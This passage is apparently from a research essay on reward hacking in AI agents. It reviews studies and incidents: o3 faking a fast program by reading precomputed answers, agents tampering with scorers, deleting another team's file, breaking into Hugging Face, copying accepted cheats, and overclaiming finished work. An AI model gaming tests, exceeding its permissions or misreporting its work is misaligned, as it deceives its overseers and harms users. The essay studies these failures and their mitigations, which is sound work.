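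Some failures begin with too little evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) tests models that have to find a hidden object by looking under cups. In one case, the object is a pink cylinder under cup 1, but the agent names cup 2 or 3, even though nothing it has seen rules out the other two. Doubling the reasoning allowed, to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text), didn't significantly change accuracy for any of the models tested, because more reasoning couldn't replace looking under more cups.

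Even in controlled experiments, a language model agent's actions can differ from what its beliefs would suggest. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates an agent's beliefs about a location from its internal activity and compares them with its preferred moves across 1,276 decisions. In one example, reasoning made the agent's estimated beliefs far less certain, but the move it then chose was much closer to the best one. Measuring beliefs and actions separately is more informative than inferring one from the other. None of the studies of test-gaming or tampering described here has yet done this while training the model with reward, when it would be easiest to distinguish a distorted belief from a changed priority.

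## Observations of frontier and deployed agents

Outside researchers can't change the reward used to train a released model, but they can watch how it behaves on scored tasks. Since 2025 they have repeatedly caught leading models cheating on tests designed to measure ability, not to provoke cheating.

### METR's findings in 2025

METR is an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, using tasks in software development and AI research. It had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes several models that cheated anyway. When OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program, it wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring system had already calculated and disrupted the timing, so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

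o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, o3 eventually cheated in every run. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench problems may also have been harder.

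Both figures may be too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and had another model read the HCAST transcripts, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they found five cases in total. The search for high scores missed two of these, and the model reading transcripts missed one.

METR didn't use its scores to train o3, so strictly speaking the model had no reward to hack. METR treats the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned in training, presumably on similar tasks where high scores were rewarded. The same caution applies to most tests of finished models.

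On many tasks, o3 seemed to know that its users would object. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably thought that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR also tried adding instructions to one task. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect, and it planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt said that the work would help scientists with real-world consequences. METR concedes that o3 may have seen through this story. People who attempted METR's tasks earned money for good scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. (They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally did so.)

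### Rates in late 2026

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

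Faisal explains that Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion did free the space, so an accurate measurement of free space would not have exposed the problem. This is closer to Shen's computing task, where agents did more real work by exceeding a limit, than to taping over a lens.

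The tracker measures cheating in scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, not in the field, and a different set of 25 would have produced different percentages. The average also hides the pattern of cheating. A model would score 4% whether it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others, or in 4% of the runs of every scenario. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely they resemble real work. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst is far too large to be due to sampling error.

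In tests of hacking skill, the measured rate of cheating depends greatly on what the auditor counts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of the attempts that passed, or about 15% of all attempts. On average, models passed 41.5% of attempts, but passed only 26.1% of attempts without cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a set of hacking tasks, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

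*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked on such tasks sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, so AISI infers that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability.

Cheating is also easy to miss in a long log. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test in which models had to find the exact commands where a research agent cheated. The typical log was over a million characters long and contained one such command. The best model scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands it found with the share of commands it flagged that were actually cheating. A detector with 65% on both would score about the same.

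Cheating rates for agents working alone can badly understate how often the same agents cheat in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that only 7% of coding agents running an OpenAI model cheated when they worked alone on problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Agents running the same model copied accepted cheats 94% of the time. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

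### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The investigators had far more material than they could read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their conclusion about the motive is therefore a judgement, though it is based on the OpenAI agents' own reasoning and messages.

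Agents later changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on OpenAI's own research computers, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). METR's investigation didn't cover that incident, so its finding about motive may not apply.

The agents at Hugging Face behaved somewhat like the one Cohen and colleagues imagined, which investigates what its reward depends on. But they were seeking information about a test score, and METR's findings don't show that they valued reward itself or planned to secure it permanently.

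### Reports from users

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of deployed agents reported in public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the incidents into 14 categories and labelled 217 (6%) as reward hacking.

That 6% is a share of complaints and not of runs, so it can't show how often agents hack their rewards. If the labels are right, the expected number of labelled reports is

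$$N \times h \times v \times w \times \ell,$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $h$ the share with reward hacking, $v$ the chance that the user notices, $w$ the chance that a user who notices posts about it where the collectors look, and $\ell$ the chance that the classifier then applies the label. The collection provides the product, 217, but none of the five factors. A rise in reports could mean that agents had become worse, or just that more people were using them.

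The factor $v$ is a particular problem for reward hacking, because a successful hack looks like a completed task. Suppose that in a million runs, agents delete important files 100 times and game a test 1,000 times. Users notice 90% of the deletions and post reports of 10% of those, giving 9 reports. They notice 10% of the gamed tests and post reports of 1% of those, giving 1 report. The collection would contain nine times as many deletions as gamed tests, although gamed tests were ten times as common.

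Machine labelling adds more uncertainty. The published figures leave out reports that the classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence, which may include ambiguous cases of reward hacking. The classifier also has separate labels for test tampering (45 reports) and metric spoofing (87 reports), both of which would usually count as reward hacking in the broad sense used here. Because one report can have several labels, the three labels together could cover anywhere from 217 to 349 reports. The site describes its contents as "Reports, not verified events", and they are best read as leads to investigate.

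### Whether better evidence would have stopped them

METR's records suggest that many of these agents knew what they were doing. Some of the agents at Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. In the fast program case, o3 knew what the user wanted and how the scoring worked, and its plan aimed to raise the score. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents reason explicitly about fooling their graders, and sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat while ignoring it.

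If this reading is right, tying the agents' beliefs to evidence would not have stopped them, just as knowing the real Oracle's location would not have stopped the NetHack agent from hallucinating one. An essay published alongside the user reports, *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, attributes their behavior to training, which selected policies that score well with graders. When deployed, the agents may therefore try to infer what a grader would reward, in which case better evidence about the grader would help them cheat.

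Some of the agents' beliefs were wrong. METR reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had. Had they known this, they might not have attacked Hugging Face, but only because they would have had an easier way to cheat. In another METR task, o3 often assumed that it had access to the answers to a programming contest and tried to read them, although there were none. Looking at the files would correct that belief, but o3 would still be ready to use the answers if it found them somewhere else.

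A false belief about what is allowed would matter more, because correcting it could stop an honest agent from cheating at all. When AISI asked about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as permitted. AISI thinks some may have genuinely misunderstood what was allowed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a test of 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model wrote a rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such a rationale could be a sincere mistake or the kind of motivated reasoning that Baum expects reward to produce.

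Spelling out the rules is a partial test of whether an agent cheats because it misread them. If misreading is the only cause, the cheating should stop. In Ozer and Nti's coding experiment, clarifying which instruction had priority stopped the cheating. In Kouremetis's audit, the strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under at least one of the prompts. Misunderstanding may explain part of the original rate, but the whole drop can't be attributed to correcting it, because the warning also gave models that already understood the rules a reason not to cheat.

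Changing the test worked better for Thaman. Simple protections cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed just as many tasks. The protections made the score harder to fake and did not depend on the models' beliefs about right and wrong. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks is only limited reassurance.

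#### Success that nobody checked

The strongest case for giving agents better contact with evidence is that some claim to have finished work without checking whether it is any good. Thaman counts skipping a verification step as one of the shortcuts. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, agents overclaimed their accomplishments and rationalised doing easier versions of tasks, particularly where they had no score they could steadily improve. Such an agent may really believe that its flawed work is sound. If so, running the check would produce a prediction error, and the agent could correct both the belief and the work.

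But reward affects whether the agent runs the check. Suppose a coding agent is 80% sure that its repair works, and that this confidence is well calibrated. An accepted report earns 1 point, running the check costs 0.1, and fixing a failed repair costs another 0.3. Checking before reporting is worth

$$1 - 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.84.$$

If the agent reports success immediately, it loses the point only when the repair has failed and the grader catches the false claim. If the grader catches false claims with probability $c$, reporting immediately earns $1 - 0.2c$ points on average, so checking first earns more only if $c$ is above 80%. With a less careful grader, training would favour the unchecked report, even though the agent's world model is accurate and was trained without reward.

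An agent can report on its work without running a check that might show a problem. Developers could run the check automatically and show the agent the result before it reports. The agent would then no longer gain by not looking, and the result would also help an agent that was merely overconfident.

Tying an agent's world model to sensory feedback would do less about deliberate deception. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. An agent that takes such steps probably already has the evidence it is hiding. A bare claim of success, by contrast, could come from an overconfident agent or from one that puts the score first. Showing the agent a failed check would help to distinguish them, because an overconfident agent should withdraw its claim,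 while one that puts the score first may repeat it.
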